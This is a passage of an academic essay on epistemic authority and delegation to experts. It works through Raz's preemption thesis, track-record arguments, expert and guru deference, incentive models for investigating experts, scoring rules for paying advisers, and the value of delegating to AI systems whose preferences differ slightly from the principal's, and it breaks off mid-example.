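A principal who has found a reliable expert will often have her own opinion on the question. Her opinion plays no further part if she hands over the decision, but if she only asks for advice, she has to work out how to combine that advice with what she already thinks. Philosophers have mostly discussed this as a problem about belief, asking whether a person's own reasons should still count once she knows that someone else is a better judge.

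The idea that an authority's judgement should replace one's own comes from Joseph Raz's theory of political authority, set out in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Raz thought that an authority's directives give us preemptive reasons, which take the place of our other reasons instead of being weighed against them, as reasons usually are. A sailor who obeys the captain only when she also thinks the order is sensible isn't treating the captain as an authority. On Raz's account, someone normally has authority over you if you are likely to act better on the reasons that already apply to you by following their directives than by trying to act on those reasons yourself.

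Linda Zagzebski extended this account to belief in her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority*. She summarises her view in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (2014), where an authority's belief replaces your other reasons and "is not simply added to them". You are justified in treating it this way if you conscientiously judge that you are more likely to reach the truth by believing what the authority believes than by working it out yourself. If the authority had believed the opposite, you would have had the same reason to believe that. In *Epistemic Authority*, even thermometers and satellite navigation systems count as authorities in this sense.

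If you have credences, the closest equivalent of preemption is Reflection applied to a single proposition. You end up with the authority's credence, whatever yours was before. Defenders of the rival total-evidence view, including Dougherty, Jäger, Lackey and Dormandy, hold that an authority's opinion is evidence, perhaps very weighty evidence, that you should consider along with everything else you know. You might still end up with the authority's credence, but your own reasons would have helped determine your credence.

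### The track-record argument

Raz's main argument for preemption concerns someone deciding whether to sell some shares. All she knows about her financial adviser is that the adviser makes the right decision more often than she does. Suppose the adviser is right 90% of the time and she is right 70% of the time.

1. If she always follows the adviser, she will be right 90% of the time.
2. Giving some weight to her own opinion changes what she does only if they disagree and she sticks to her own view. Let k be the proportion of their disagreements in which she does this.
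3. When they agree, they are right or wrong together, so the whole difference of 20 percentage points between their records comes from their disagreements.
4. If the disagreements in which she sticks to her own view are typical of the rest, she gives up a proportion k of that difference. Her success rate is 0.9 − k × (0.9 − 0.7).

If she stuck to her own view in half of her disagreements with the adviser, she would be right only 80% of the time. Her success rate is highest when k is 0, meaning she replaces her judgement with the adviser's every time.

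The arithmetic is correct, but it counts mistakes without accounting for how bad each one is. Keren points out in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief* that the argument needs an assumption about this, such as that wrongly selling is as bad as wrongly keeping. For example, the owner of the oil tank has a credence of 0.2 in a leak, sealing the tank costs 15 units, and an unsealed leak costs 100. An adviser who always says that the tank is sound is right 80% of the time. If she always seals the tank, she takes the best action only 20% of the time, but she loses 15 units, compared with an average of 20 if she follows the adviser.

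Step 4 also assumes that she can't tell which disagreements the adviser is wrong about. Suppose she is certain that the adviser is mistaken in 3% of all cases, and she is always correct about this. If she followed the adviser in every other case, she would be right 93% of the time. Defenders of the argument reply that anyone who can reliably spot these mistakes is the better judge of those questions, so the adviser was never an authority for her on them. This reply protects the argument by narrowing what counts as an authority, but it requires her to know where the adviser's authority ends before she can use the argument.

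Keren accepts preemption but thinks the argument fails for beliefs, because a believer can also suspend judgement. Suppose the principal and the adviser make their mistakes independently, and they are both right 63% of the time, both wrong 3% of the time, and disagree the other 34%. If the principal suspends judgement whenever they disagree, she will have a true belief 63% of the time and a false belief 3% of the time, compared with 90% and 10% if she always follows the adviser. On these figures, suspending judgement is worthwhile only if a false belief is almost four times as bad as a true belief is good.

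Zagzebski replies that the authority can suspend judgement too, and that your record will still be better if you follow the authority in both believing and suspending judgement. This reply works only if you learn nothing new from the disagreement. When you and the authority disagree, the authority is right only about 79% of the time, and doesn't know that you disagree. If a false belief is five times as bad as a true belief is good, an authority who is 90% reliable should form a belief, but you should suspend judgement if you know about the disagreement.

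If the principal based her opinion on part of the adviser's evidence, and understood it less well, the adviser might be right 90% of the time whether or not she agreed. She would then gain nothing by considering her own opinion. The track-record argument is therefore sound when the principal's opinion adds no information to the adviser's and all her mistakes would be equally bad.

Another of Keren's objections applies to belief but not to delegation. Al knows that he is very likely to get a question wrong by himself, and slightly less likely if he defers to Sue, a second-year student. That doesn't justify him in believing what Sue believes, because an unreliable belief is unjustified even if every alternative is worse. But an action only has to be the best one available. If Al has to act on one of many possible answers and his only alternative is to choose it himself, he should let Sue choose.

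### Absurd advice and blind trust

Critics of preemption often discuss a doctor who has always given good advice and one day tells a patient to take 4,000 pills every hour. If the doctor is an authority, preemption seems to require the patient to believe she should take them. It also seems to leave her no way to notice the mistake, since her own reasons for thinking the advice absurd no longer count.

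Defenders reply that she has made two separate judgements, one about the pills and one about the doctor. She can follow the rule "if you judge that someone is a better judge than you, defer" either by deferring or by withdrawing her judgement that the doctor is the better judge. Even if her reasons for doubting the advice no longer bear directly on whether to take the pills, she can still use them to assess the doctor.

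She can use probability theory to work out which judgement to give up. Suppose she begins 99% confident that the doctor is thinking clearly. A doctor who is thinking clearly might give this advice to one patient in a million, and one who is confused or has misspoken might give it to one in a thousand. The advice is then about ten times as likely to have come from a doctor who isn't thinking clearly (0.01 × 0.001 against 0.99 × 0.000001), so she should now be about 91% confident that the doctor is confused or has misspoken.

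Someone who trusts an authority can't withdraw that trust whenever it suits her. Zagzebski discusses a church member who concludes, after careful reflection, that the church is no more likely than she is to be right about a particular teaching. If she reaches such conclusions very often, she will have less reason to believe that the church is generally more likely to be right than she is.

*Preemptive Authority* defends preemption without allowing people to reject an expert's judgement just because it is outrageous. Some outrageous judgements are true. For example, moving clocks do run slow, though this can sound outrageous at first. The paper argues that preemption still lets laypeople reject some outrageous judgements on other grounds, though not all of them. A patient who notices that her doctor is slurring his words can reject his judgement without relying on any medical opinions of her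 own.

Absurd advice at least gives the patient a warning. *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* raises the problem of predatory experts, and such an expert would have good reason to keep his advice plausible. His victim can withdraw her trust only if she still treats her own unease as evidence about him. If preemption required her to ignore that unease, the objection would be decisive. Defenders of preemption can avoid the objection by applying it only to the question the expert has answered, and not to whether he deserves trust. But they then rely on her total evidence when she judges whether to trust him, which is when she most needs protection.

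Deference should also allow for uncertainty about who is an authority. Elga notes that even a perfect adviser doesn't deserve absolute trust, because you shouldn't be certain that you can identify good advisers. One proposal is to average the adviser's credence with your own, weighting the adviser's by your confidence that they are the better judge. If you are 95% confident of this, the adviser's credence is 0.9 and yours was 0.2, your new credence would be 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.865.

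This means accepting the total-evidence view in principle, since your own opinion now makes a difference, though a very small one when the expert is well established. The weight also has to reflect your confidence after you hear the advice. In the example of the pills, that confidence falls from 99% to about 9%.

*Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) presents a difficulty that arises even when the authority is right and the two people already agree. Suppose a student has proved a theorem and then learns that her professor believes it too. Under preemption, she should replace her proof with the fact that her professor believes the theorem. Her belief would be no less accurate, but it would no longer rest on her understanding, and she would have nothing to support it if she learned that the professor had only been guessing. This is a reason against preemption for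 anyone who values more than accuracy, but not against delegation, because she can let the professor make a decision that depends on the theorem and still keep her proof.

### Experts and gurus

Sometimes you have evidence that the authority lacks. Elga imagines that his weather forecaster's credence in rain is 5%, but she doesn't know that he has been seeding the clouds. He should adopt the credence she would have if she knew about the seeding, rather than adopt her actual credence or ignore it.

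In Elga's terms, he treats the forecaster as an expert if he adopts her actual credences, which is Reflection. He treats her as a guru if he adopts her credences given his extra evidence X:

π(q | P = ρ) = ρ(q | X).

New Reflection has the same form, except that the extra information is that these credences are the expert's.

Departing from an authority's opinion can make you more accurate if the authority is a guru, someone whose judgement you trust but who lacks some of your evidence. Suppose an amateur detective finds a clue that the police have missed. The chief inspector has all the police files, so she may still be more accurate than he is about who committed the murder. But he would be more accurate than either of them is now if he adopted the credence she would have after learning about the clue.

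To do this, he has to be sure that the clue is new to her. If her credence of 0.86 in a suspect's guilt already takes the clue into account, and he raises his own above 0.86 because of it, he counts the clue twice. He also has to know how she would interpret it. A clue that seems to him to incriminate one suspect might, together with the police files, incriminate another. If he can't tell, he would do better to give her the clue and wait for her new opinion.

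This case does not fully support either side of the debate. The detective uses his own evidence, which simple preemption forbids. But he weighs it as the inspector would, and his own verdict on the suspects still plays no part.

A guru is not necessarily a good delegate, because she will act on the credences she actually has. Suppose the forecaster's credence in rain would rise from 5% to 70% if she knew about the seeding. Without that knowledge, she will decline a ticket that costs 0.3 and pays 1 if it rains. Elga, who should be 70% confident of rain, would expect to gain 0.4 by buying it. He should either tell her about the seeding before he lets her decide or make the decision himself.

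### Three policies for one ticket

A principal can sometimes improve on an authority's opinion even if she has no clue to pass on. In the earlier example with four equally likely worlds, she totally trusts the expert about a proposition q but does not satisfy Reflection, because learning that his credence was 0.6 would leave hers at 0.5.

For a ticket that costs 0.55 and pays 1 if q is true, she did better by letting him decide whether to buy it than by deciding alone. She does better still if she hears his credence first and then decides herself, because she then buys the ticket only in world 1.

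| World | Is q true? | Expert's credence | Deciding alone | Delegating | Hearing him, then deciding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 1 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 2 | Yes | 0.6 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 3 | No | 0.6 | 0 | −0.55 | 0 |
| 4 | No | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected value | | | 0 | 0.0875 | 0.1125 |

Her expected accuracy, measured by the Brier score, gives the same ranking. She expects a penalty of 0.25 for her present credence, 0.13 for the expert's and 0.125 for the credence she would have after hearing his. This contradicts the expected-accuracy version of the track-record argument, according to which she can't do as well as a more accurate authority unless she adopts his credence.

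She manages this even though she can't identify his mistakes. When his credence is 0.6, she can't tell whether the world is 2 or 3, so she doesn't know whether the ticket will win. She knows only that 0.6 is slightly too high. A defender of preemption could say that he is therefore no authority when his credence is 0.6. But she has to decide whether to delegate before she knows his credence, and at that point he is the better judge.

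Trust is therefore a good reason to prefer delegating to deciding alone, but not to prefer delegating to listening and then deciding. Those two policies are equally good for every ticket on q only if she satisfies Reflection about q:

- If her credence after each possible report would be the same as the expert's, she would make the same choices as he would, apart from ties.
- If her credence after some report would be different, a ticket priced between the two credences would lead them to make different choices after that report. She would expect to do better with her own.

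In the example, the two policies differ only for tickets that cost between 0.5 and 0.6. At any other price, she would make the same choice as the expert after every report, even though she doesn't always share his credence.

The total-evidence view is the better general account of what a principal should believe if she updates by conditioning. Her credences before the authority's report already reflect her other evidence, so conditioning on the report takes everything into account. Preemption is correct in the special case where the result equals the authority's credence, as it does under Reflection. Raz's argument doesn't show that preemption is better in general, because it compares always following the authority only with sticking to one's own view in an arbitrary share of disagreements, and there are better ways to use one's own opinion.

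### When delegating is better than listening

The total-evidence view assumes that the principal can hear the authority's opinion and respond to it correctly without spending time, effort or money. Delegation can be the better choice when any part of this assumption is false.

If the ticket costs 0.55, hearing the expert first is worth only 0.025 more to her than delegating, so she should delegate if a consultation costs more than that. If the ticket costs 0.7, hearing the expert first is worth no more than delegating, so she should delegate if a consultation costs anything at all.

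The slower, more reliable ways of assessing what experts think can take too long to be useful for a decision. Roussos (2020), in *Policymaking under scientific uncertainty*, describes policymakers consulting panels of experts, whose sessions can last from a few days to a few weeks. Roussos's example is a policymaker planning London's flood defences for the next fifty years, who can probably wait for a panel. Someone who has to decide tonight whether to close a flood barrier doesn't have time for one, and should leave the decision to an engineer she trusts.

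Even if the expert's opinion reaches her in time, she may misunderstand it. Suppose that whenever she does, she declines the ticket at 0.55. If her chance of misunderstanding is more than two in nine, whatever the report, listening is worth less to her than delegating.

She could also understand every report but give it too little weight. Suppose she always moves her credence halfway from 0.5 to the expert's, and a ticket costs 0.8. The expert would buy it only in world 1, so delegating is worth 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05. If she heard that his credence was 1, she would move only to 0.75 and decline the ticket, so listening would be worth nothing. A person who gives her own opinion too much weight can therefore do worse by following the total-evidence view than by delegating, even though the view is correct in principle.

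This may be the best remaining case for preemption, as a rule for people who know they would weigh the evidence badly, but the rule may be hard to follow. According to Zagzebski, Dougherty doubts that anyone can preempt, and Zagzebski agrees that the psychology needs close investigation. Delegation avoids this difficulty, because the principal can go on thinking the expert is wrong without her opinion affecting the choice.

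### Advice from AI systems

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, applies the debate to AI systems that are more reliable than their users in some domain, such as the analysis of medical scans. Lange rejects preemption, the view that such a system's output should replace the user's own reasons, and argues that the usual objections to it are even stronger for AI. Users may be too impressed by a system's record and assume it has already taken their reasons into account. Systems also influence what their users read and believe, and show none of the hesitation or incoherence that might reveal an unreliable human. And a doctor who gives up her own reasoning for an unexplained diagnosis gets no other reasons in return.

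Lange's alternative is to treat the output as one reason among others. The user should withhold or reconsider deference in four circumstances:

- the question is outside the domain in which the system has proved reliable;
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable person or system disagrees;
- the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

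Otherwise, the user defers. Lange argues that this arrangement keeps people's expertise from declining and gives them a reason, not purely moral, to oversee AI systems.

In practice, this is close to preemption with four exceptions. The last covers the cases in which Elga would treat an adviser as a guru, but a doctor may find it hard to apply to an opaque system, since she can't easily tell what the system has considered or how it would respond to her extra evidence. The second exception may also give up too much. If she knows that diagnoses the system rates at 60% are correct only half the time, she can use the corrected figure when she has time to decide for herself. When she doesn't have time, the system may still be a better judge than she is, just as letting the expert with the overconfident credence of 0.6 decide was worth 0.0875 to the principal.

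## Agents who must first gather the evidence

In the theory so far, the expert's credences were fixed before the principal chose whether to delegate. But a lawyer or an engineer often knows little about a case at the start and has to decide how much work to put into it. How hard such an expert investigates can depend on whether he will get to make the decision. The principal therefore has to consider what the expert would find out, as well as whether he would choose well given what he knows.

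### Authority and effort

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) describes a principal and an agent who must pick one of several projects that all look alike at first. Some of the projects are so bad that neither party would pick at random. Each party can work to find out what the projects are worth. If only one of them finds out, that party's favourite goes ahead, whoever has the right to decide. Aghion and Tirole say that when an uninformed principal simply accepts the agent's proposals, the agent has real authority, even though the principal has formal authority.

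The right to decide matters only when both parties have found out. Suppose each party's favourite is worth 1 to that party and α to the other, where α measures how far their interests agree. The principal finds out with probability x and the expert with probability y, and these chances cost them x² and y². If she has the last word, delegation's alternative is worth

x + (1 − x) × y × α − x²

to her. If he has the last word, she gets

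y × α + (1 − y) × x − x².

When she can overrule him, his work pays off only if she has found nothing, so an extra unit of y is worth 1 − x to him. When she can't, it is worth 1 − αx, which is more. In equilibrium, he therefore works harder and she works less when she can't overrule him.

| α | Who has the last word | Her chance of finding out | His chance of finding out | Worth to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
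| 0.5 | Principal | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.327 |
| 0.5 | Expert | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.296 |
| 0.8 | Principal | 0.375 | 0.3125 | 0.391 |
| 0.8 | Expert | 0.3125 | 0.375 | 0.398 |
| 1 | Either | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.444 |

At 0.5, she loses more from giving up control than she gains from his extra effort, but at 0.8 she gains more than she loses. If their interests coincide, she loses nothing by giving up control, and it makes no difference who has the right to decide.

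Even then, each of them makes less effort because the other might find the answer. If the principal could not investigate at all, the expert would raise his chance of finding out from 1/3 to 1/2, and she would get 0.5 instead of 0.444. She can't achieve this by promising not to investigate, because once he was working that hard, she would gain by investigating a little herself, so something else has to stop her. Aghion and Tirole point out that a principal who supervises too many people, or who has to decide urgently, interferes less and so encourages initiative.

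### Why the starting belief matters

The expert in this example bears the whole cost of his search, so he stops sooner than the principal would like. In *Optimally Biased Expertise*, Ilinov, Matveenko and colleagues (2022) ask whether she can reduce this problem by choosing an expert whose opinion differs from hers.

Suppose a machine has stopped because of a fault in either the pump or the valve, and there is time to repair only one. The right repair has a utility of 1 for both the principal and the expert, and the wrong one 0. The principal's credence that the pump is at fault is 0.7.

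In the simplest version, an inspection reveals the fault for certain but lowers the expert's payoff by 0.4. Before subtracting that 0.4, an expert who shares her credence of 0.7 expects to gain only 0.3 by inspecting, so he repairs the pump without inspecting it, and her expected payoff is 0.7. An expert who is evenly split expects to gain 0.5, so he inspects, and she gets 1. With this kind of inspection, the most undecided expert is always at least as good for her as any other.

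In the full model, the expert can choose any test, however precise and however lopsided. He pays in proportion to the uncertainty he expects the test to remove, which Ilinov and colleagues measure by entropy. If his credence in the pump is m, his uncertainty is

H(m) = −m ln m − (1 − m) ln(1 − m).

This is about 0.69 at a credence of 0.5, 0.61 at 0.7 and 0.50 at 0.8, and it is 0 when he is certain. Removing each unit takes λ in mental effort by the expert, so the principal bears none of it.

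His best plan, if he investigates at all, is to finish equally confident whichever repair he chooses. Call that level of confidence q. His chance of making the right repair is then q, and the investigation costs λ × (H(m) − H(q)). The difference between the two is largest when

ln(q/(1 − q)) = 1/λ.

His starting credence does not appear in this equation. If λ is about 0.72, he investigates until he is 80% confident of one fault or the other, whatever his starting credence was. If he is already that confident, he doesn't investigate.

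An expert's starting credence determines which tests will bring him to his final credence. He must expect his credence after the test to equal, on average, his credence before it. So an expert who starts at 0.7 and will finish at either 0.8 or 0.2 must give himself a five in six chance of finishing at 0.8. The easiest test for him nearly always confirms what he already thinks, and it misses most valve faults.

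| Expert's starting credence in the pump | Uncertainty removed | Repairs the pump if it is at fault | Repairs the valve if it is at fault | Worth to the principal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.597 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.800 |
| 0.6 | 0.17 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.822 |
| 0.7 | 0.11 | 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.800 |
| 0.8 or more | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.700 |

The principal does best with the expert at 0.6. He investigates more than the expert who agrees with her, but still attends more to the fault she thinks more likely. The undecided expert learns the most, but he spreads his attention too evenly for her, so he is worth exactly as much to her as the like-minded one. The expert at 0.3 learns as much as the one at 0.7, but she would do better to repair the pump without consulting anyone. Ilinov and colleagues plot a case with a principal at 0.7, where the best expert is again at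 about 0.6, and experts between about 0.15 and 0.25 investigate but are worse for her than no investigation.

To find the best expert in general, let c be the principal's credence in the pump and let o be the expert's odds, m/(1 − m). Among experts who investigate, the principal's expected utility is highest when

c/o + (1 − c) × o

is lowest, which happens when o² = c/(1 − c). The best expert's odds are the square root of hers. Her odds at 0.7 are 7 to 3, or about 2.33, so his should be about 1.53, which is a credence of 0.604. The cost of information has dropped out, so the same expert is best whether investigating is cheap or expensive.

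If she is 90% confident that the pump is at fault, her odds are 9 to 1 and the best expert's are 3 to 1, so he is 75% confident. He is worth 0.907 to her, while a like-minded expert, who would repair the pump without investigating, is worth 0.9. An undecided expert is worth only 0.8, because in her view his extra learning does more harm than good.

### A better delegate whom she trusts less

The principal values the expert at 0.7, who began with her credences and updates as she would, but she does not value the expert at 0.6. If the second expert decides to repair the pump, his credence that it is at fault is 0.8, but hers would be 0.86 once she learned his choice. If he decides to repair the valve, their credences in the pump would be 0.2 and 0.28. Suppose he also had to decide, on the same evidence, whether to buy a ticket that costs 0.25 and pays 1 if the pump is at fault. If he had chosen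 the valve, he would decline the ticket, but she would want to buy it. She therefore expects to lose about 0.008 by letting him decide instead of buying it outright.

Yet he is the better delegate for the repair itself. Valuing compares an expert only with deciding alone, so it doesn't guarantee that the expert will gather as much evidence as another would. A principal who hires for one kind of task can reasonably choose an expert they trust slightly less if he will do more work, but a principal who gives someone general power to decide has no assurance that this trade is worth making.

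The advantage depends on who bears the burden of the investigation. If the principal bore it just as the expert does, an expert who shared her credences would make exactly the trade-off she wanted.

It also depends on treating the difference of opinion as a plain disagreement. If the expert's credence were 0.6 because he had noticed something about the valve, his opinion would be evidence, and she should change her own before choosing anyone. Ilinov and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the parties start from different credences that everyone knows. They concede that real experts might misrepresent their opinions to get the job.

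Ilinov and colleagues also assume an entropy cost. They think their main conclusions would hold under a different cost, but the square-root rule would not, since the undecided expert was best with the all-or-nothing inspection. In the 2025 revision, they claim that the benefit of a small misalignment always outweighs the harm. The model above supports this where a like-minded expert would already investigate and the principal leans one way. But if she is at 0.9, an expert at 0.88 investigates no more than one at 0.9. The paper seems not to have appeared in a journal, since CitEc's *Egor Starkov*, a record of one co-author's publications, lists it only as a working paper.

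The principal might prefer to hear a recommendation and keep the decision. In the earlier examples this could only help her, because the expert already had his evidence. Here, the expert may investigate less if he expects her to overrule him. Ilinov and colleagues prove that there is an equilibrium in which the best expert investigates just as he would if he made the decision himself, and she always follows his advice. In the example, she would follow the expert at 0.6 because, after either recommendation, she thinks the repair he favours is more likely to work. She would ignore the expert at 0.3 if he recommended the valve, because she would still be 58% confident of the pump.

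But there is also an equilibrium in which she ignores all advice and the expert, knowing this, doesn't investigate, and delegating rules that out. The result also depends on each action being either right or wrong. If she were choosing an amount to spend, she would want to adjust every recommendation a little towards her own view, and the equivalence could fail.

She has other ways to get the same behaviour. A bonus for repairing the valve would make the like-minded expert look harder for valve faults, and so would a slight personal preference for valve repairs. Ilinov and colleagues show that neither can improve on the best choice of starting belief in this model. Forbidding the repair that looks best at the outset doesn't help either, because it would force the expert to think about the alternatives but stop him from choosing the repair most likely to be right.

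### Paying an expert who has no stake

All these experts cared about the repair. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer consider an expert who cares only about his fee. He recommends an action to the principal and predicts its outcome. She follows the recommendation and pays him based on his prediction and what happens. She never sees what another action would have led to. Oesterheld and Conitzer ask which payments make it best for him to predict honestly and to recommend the action with the highest expected utility for her.

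A strictly proper scoring rule rewards honest forecasts of events that the forecaster can't influence, such as rain. It fails here because the expert's recommendation determines which event he forecasts. Suppose plan A succeeds with probability 0.6 and plan B with probability 0.1, and success is worth 1 to the principal. If she pays him a fee of 1 minus the Brier penalty, an honest forecast earns him 0.76 on average for plan A and 0.91 for plan B. He recommends plan B because its outcome is easier to predict, even though it will probably fail.

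With a forecast of 0.1, he receives a fee of 0.99 if her plan fails and 0.19 if it succeeds, so he has a financial interest in its failure.

Oesterheld and Conitzer show that every payment rule that works amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the project, where a share pays 1 for each unit of utility the principal gets. Leaving aside any private evidence of hers, let r be the expected utility he reports and u the utility she actually obtains. The payment is

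f(r) × (u − r) + the integral from 0 to r of f(z) dz,

plus any constant. Here f(r) is the number of shares he ends up with, which must never be negative and must never fall as r rises.

If he reports honestly, the first term is 0 on average. The remaining integral grows with the true expected utility as long as he holds some shares, so he wants to recommend the best action. He also gains nothing by misreporting, because an exaggerated report makes him buy extra shares for more than he thinks they are worth, and too low a report makes him pass up shares worth more than their price.

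If expected utilities are positive, the simplest rule that gives him a strict incentive to report the expected utility sets f(r) = r, which makes the payment r × u − r²/2.

| Recommendation | Reported expected utility | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 0.6 (honest) | 0.180 |
| Plan A | 0.8 | 0.160 |
| Plan B | 0.1 (honest) | 0.005 |
| Plan B | 0.6 | −0.120 |

Adding one full share to the Brier fee fixes it in this example. The agent then expects 1.36 from plan A and 1.01 from plan B. This works because there are only two outcomes, so his forecast equals the expected utility.

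With more outcomes, the principal can't strictly reward the agent for accurately reporting anything about the recommended action's outcome except its expected utility. Suppose two actions had the same expected utility, but an honest forecast of the more predictable one earned more. If the other action became very slightly better, he would still recommend the predictable one, wrongly. So honest forecasts with equal expected utility must earn the same. But if she strictly rewarded him for the details, an honest forecast of a half-and-half mixture of the two distributions would earn less than the average of the two separate forecasts. This is a contradiction, because the mixture has the same expected utility. She therefore can't strictly reward him for stating how risky plan A is, though she can still use the Brier score for facts that his advice doesn't affect.

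Chen, Kash and colleagues got around this limit by having the principal sometimes pick an action at random. If she follows plan B only 1% of the time, she multiplies the score for its forecast by 100 whenever she does. On average, the expert is then paid as if she had tested every forecast, so he is honest about all of them. But she has to be willing to carry out a plan she believes is bad, and to make or demand a very large payment when she does.

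The same ban on betting against the project generally applies when she consults several experts. Oesterheld and Conitzer find that such a rule can also pay an expert whose information turns out to be useless to her. In a prediction market, by contrast, someone who adds no information expects to earn nothing.

### Shares and shared preferences

An expert who already shares the principal's utility function has the same incentives as someone with a fixed share. He needs no payment to recommend the best action, and he has no reason to lie about its expected utility, but he has no strict reason to report it exactly. This is enough if the principal only wants him to decide. If she also wants his estimate of the expected utility, perhaps to set a budget, she needs a rule with rising share prices.

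If an expert has no stake of his own, even a small fixed share makes honest advice his best policy once he has the evidence, but it may not make him gather any. In the repair example, suppose the expert's only interest is a 10% share in the result, and investigating costs him the same as before. He would stop investigating at a confidence of about 0.53 instead of 0.8. If he started at 0.6 or 0.7, he would not investigate at all, and the principal would be paying for advice based only on his initial belief. To make him work as hard as an expert who shares her preferences, she would have to give him everything the repair is worth to her.

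## Likely decisions and partly shared preferences

No principal will face every decision problem, and she usually has some idea of which ones will come up. An expert who would choose badly only in cases that never arise does her no harm. Herrmann and colleagues, who study delegation to AI systems, extend the theory to account for which decisions the principal is likely to face. They also drop the assumption that the expert's preferences match hers exactly.

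### Weighting decisions by how likely they are

Suppose for now that preferences are still shared, and that each decision is whether to accept a gamble or decline it for 0. The principal has a probability distribution, μ, over the gambles that might come up. As in Konek's score, the size of a mistake is the amount lost by accepting a gamble or missed by declining it. The expected loss of a policy is

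L is the sum, over all worlds w, of π(w) times the expected size of the mistake in w for a gamble drawn from μ.

The principal should delegate if the expert's expected loss is no higher than her own. The loss from a choice is the amount by which its payoff falls short of what someone who knew which world was actual would get by accepting every gamble that wins there and declining the rest. Since the principal and the expert are both compared with that same person, whoever has the lower expected loss has the higher expected payoff.

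Suppose every gamble is a ticket on one proposition. Then μ is a distribution of ticket prices, and a principal who knows μ needs only the scoring rule whose weights match μ.

For example, the principal did not value the overconfident expert who would pay up to 0.9 for a ticket on world 1. But if the price of the ticket is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, she expects to gain 0.0375 per ticket by delegating. If the price is always between 0.75 and 0.9, she expects to lose 0.0125 per ticket by delegating, so she should decide for herself.

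The method has limits even when she knows μ. It assumes that the offers she gets are unrelated to which world is actual, so it doesn't protect her from a seller who makes an offer because he knows it is a bad one. Herrmann and colleagues suggest extending the method by letting μ depend on the world. The method also considers only choices between accepting and declining. The weather expert with five possible forecasts could be trusted with either of two bets alone, but not with a choice between them.

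### Handing over everything to an expert with other preferences

To let preferences differ, we have to separate an option's consequences from how good they are. An act assigns each world a consequence, such as a sum of money or a repaired machine. The principal's utility function, u, and the expert's, V, each assign a number to every consequence. The expert's outlook consists of its credences and utilities, and the principal may be unsure about both. Let [w] be the proposition that the expert has the outlook it has in world w.

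Theorem 3.4 of Herrmann and colleagues assumes that the expert is certain of its own credences and utilities. The principal then values the expert if and only if, for all acts a and b and every world w,

if Eπ(u(a) | [w]) > Eπ(u(b) | [w]), then E_w(V_w(a)) > E_w(V_w(b)),

where E_w and V_w are the expert's expectations and utilities in w. In words, if she would prefer a to b on learning the expert's outlook, the expert must prefer a to b too.

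The proof uses the same trick as the proof about Reflection. Suppose the principal would prefer a on learning that the expert has a certain outlook, but an expert with that outlook prefers b. Suppose also that the expert must choose between two acts that have identical consequences unless it has that outlook, in which case one is equivalent to a and the other to b. The expert is certain of its own outlook, so if it has that one, it picks the act equivalent to b. The principal therefore loses if the expert has that outlook and gains nothing otherwise. For the other direction, suppose the expert's ranking agrees with hers under every outlook. Then it always picks something she would have been content to pick on learning its outlook, and Good's argument applies.

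The theorem also assumes that any two acts can be combined into one that follows the first if a given proposition is true and the second if it is false. Some act must guarantee each of two consequences, one of which the principal prefers to the other. And if the expert is indifferent between two acts, the principal must think it might pick either. The theorem does not cover modest experts, so it extends the equivalence between valuing and Reflection but not the one between valuing and Total Trust.

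The condition is demanding, as a small example shows. Suppose a patient gives full recovery a utility of 1, partial recovery 0.5 and no recovery 0. Her doctor agrees with her about all the probabilities and the other two utilities, but gives partial recovery 0.6. The options are a drug that guarantees partial recovery and an operation that has a 55% chance of full recovery and otherwise brings no recovery. The operation has a higher expected utility for her (0.55 against 0.5), but the doctor would choose the drug (0.6 against 0.55). She expects to lose 0.05 by delegating, so she does not value the doctor.

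The difference matters only because a treatment with a success rate between 50% and 60% might be available. If the outcome of every uncertain treatment depended on one toss of a fair coin, the doctor would never choose anything the patient thought worse. An expert that might face finer choices therefore needs preferences closer to the principal's.

Herrmann and colleagues call this near-perfect alignment and think it helps explain why full automation might be a bad idea even with capable AI systems. Their theorem supports that view for an AI system with power over every decision. It is barely relevant to a system with a narrow job, because such a system never faces most of the choices that would reveal a difference in preferences.

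### How much bias one decision can absorb

In one of their examples, a box contains −5, 3 or 8, with equal probability. If someone opens it, the principal gets what is inside, and otherwise she gets 0. If she decides alone, she opens it, for an expected payoff of 2. Before deciding, an expert can look into another box, where he sees one of the two amounts that are not in hers. But opening her box is worth either 4 more to him than to her or 3 less, with equal probability, and she doesn't know which.

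We can work out what he is worth to her for any such bias. The remaining amounts average 5.5 if he has ruled out −5, 1.5 if he has ruled out 3, and −1 if he has ruled out 8. He opens the box if this average plus his bias is positive.

| Expert's bias towards opening | When he opens the box | Worth to the principal |
|---|---|---|
| Below −5.5 | Never | 0 |
| −5.5 to −1.5 | Only if he has ruled out −5 | 1.83 |
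| −1.5 to 1 | Unless he has ruled out 8 | 2.33 |
| Above 1 | Always | 2 |

An expert with a bias between −1.5 and 1 makes exactly the choices she would want him to make. With a bias of 4, he ignores what he has learned and does what she would have done herself, so delegating is worth 2. With a bias of −3, he is too reluctant to open the box, and delegating is worth about 1.83. She thinks 4 and −3 equally likely, so delegating is worth 23/12 on average, or about 1.92. That is slightly less than the 2 she would get by deciding for herself, so she should not delegate.

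Herrmann and colleagues reach the same verdict with a score that subtracts expected gains from expected losses, so lower is better. They give the principal −2 and the expert −11/12, but the expert's score contains an arithmetic error. Their list of the twelve possible cases includes six in which he opens a winning box, but their total includes the gains from only four of them. With the missing gains of 3 and 8 included, his score is −22/12, which is still worse than her −24/12.

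### A fee that costs too much

In another of their examples, the expert charges for his services, and the error changes the verdict. The box contains −400, 25, 100 or 225 dollars. Its average value is −12.50 dollars, so the principal would leave it closed. The expert again looks into another box and rules out one amount. His utility is the square root of the amount for a gain and minus the square root of the amount lost for a loss, so he values the four amounts at −20, 5, 10 and 15. The principal pays him 50 dollars, though in the detailed calculation she pays only when he opens the box.

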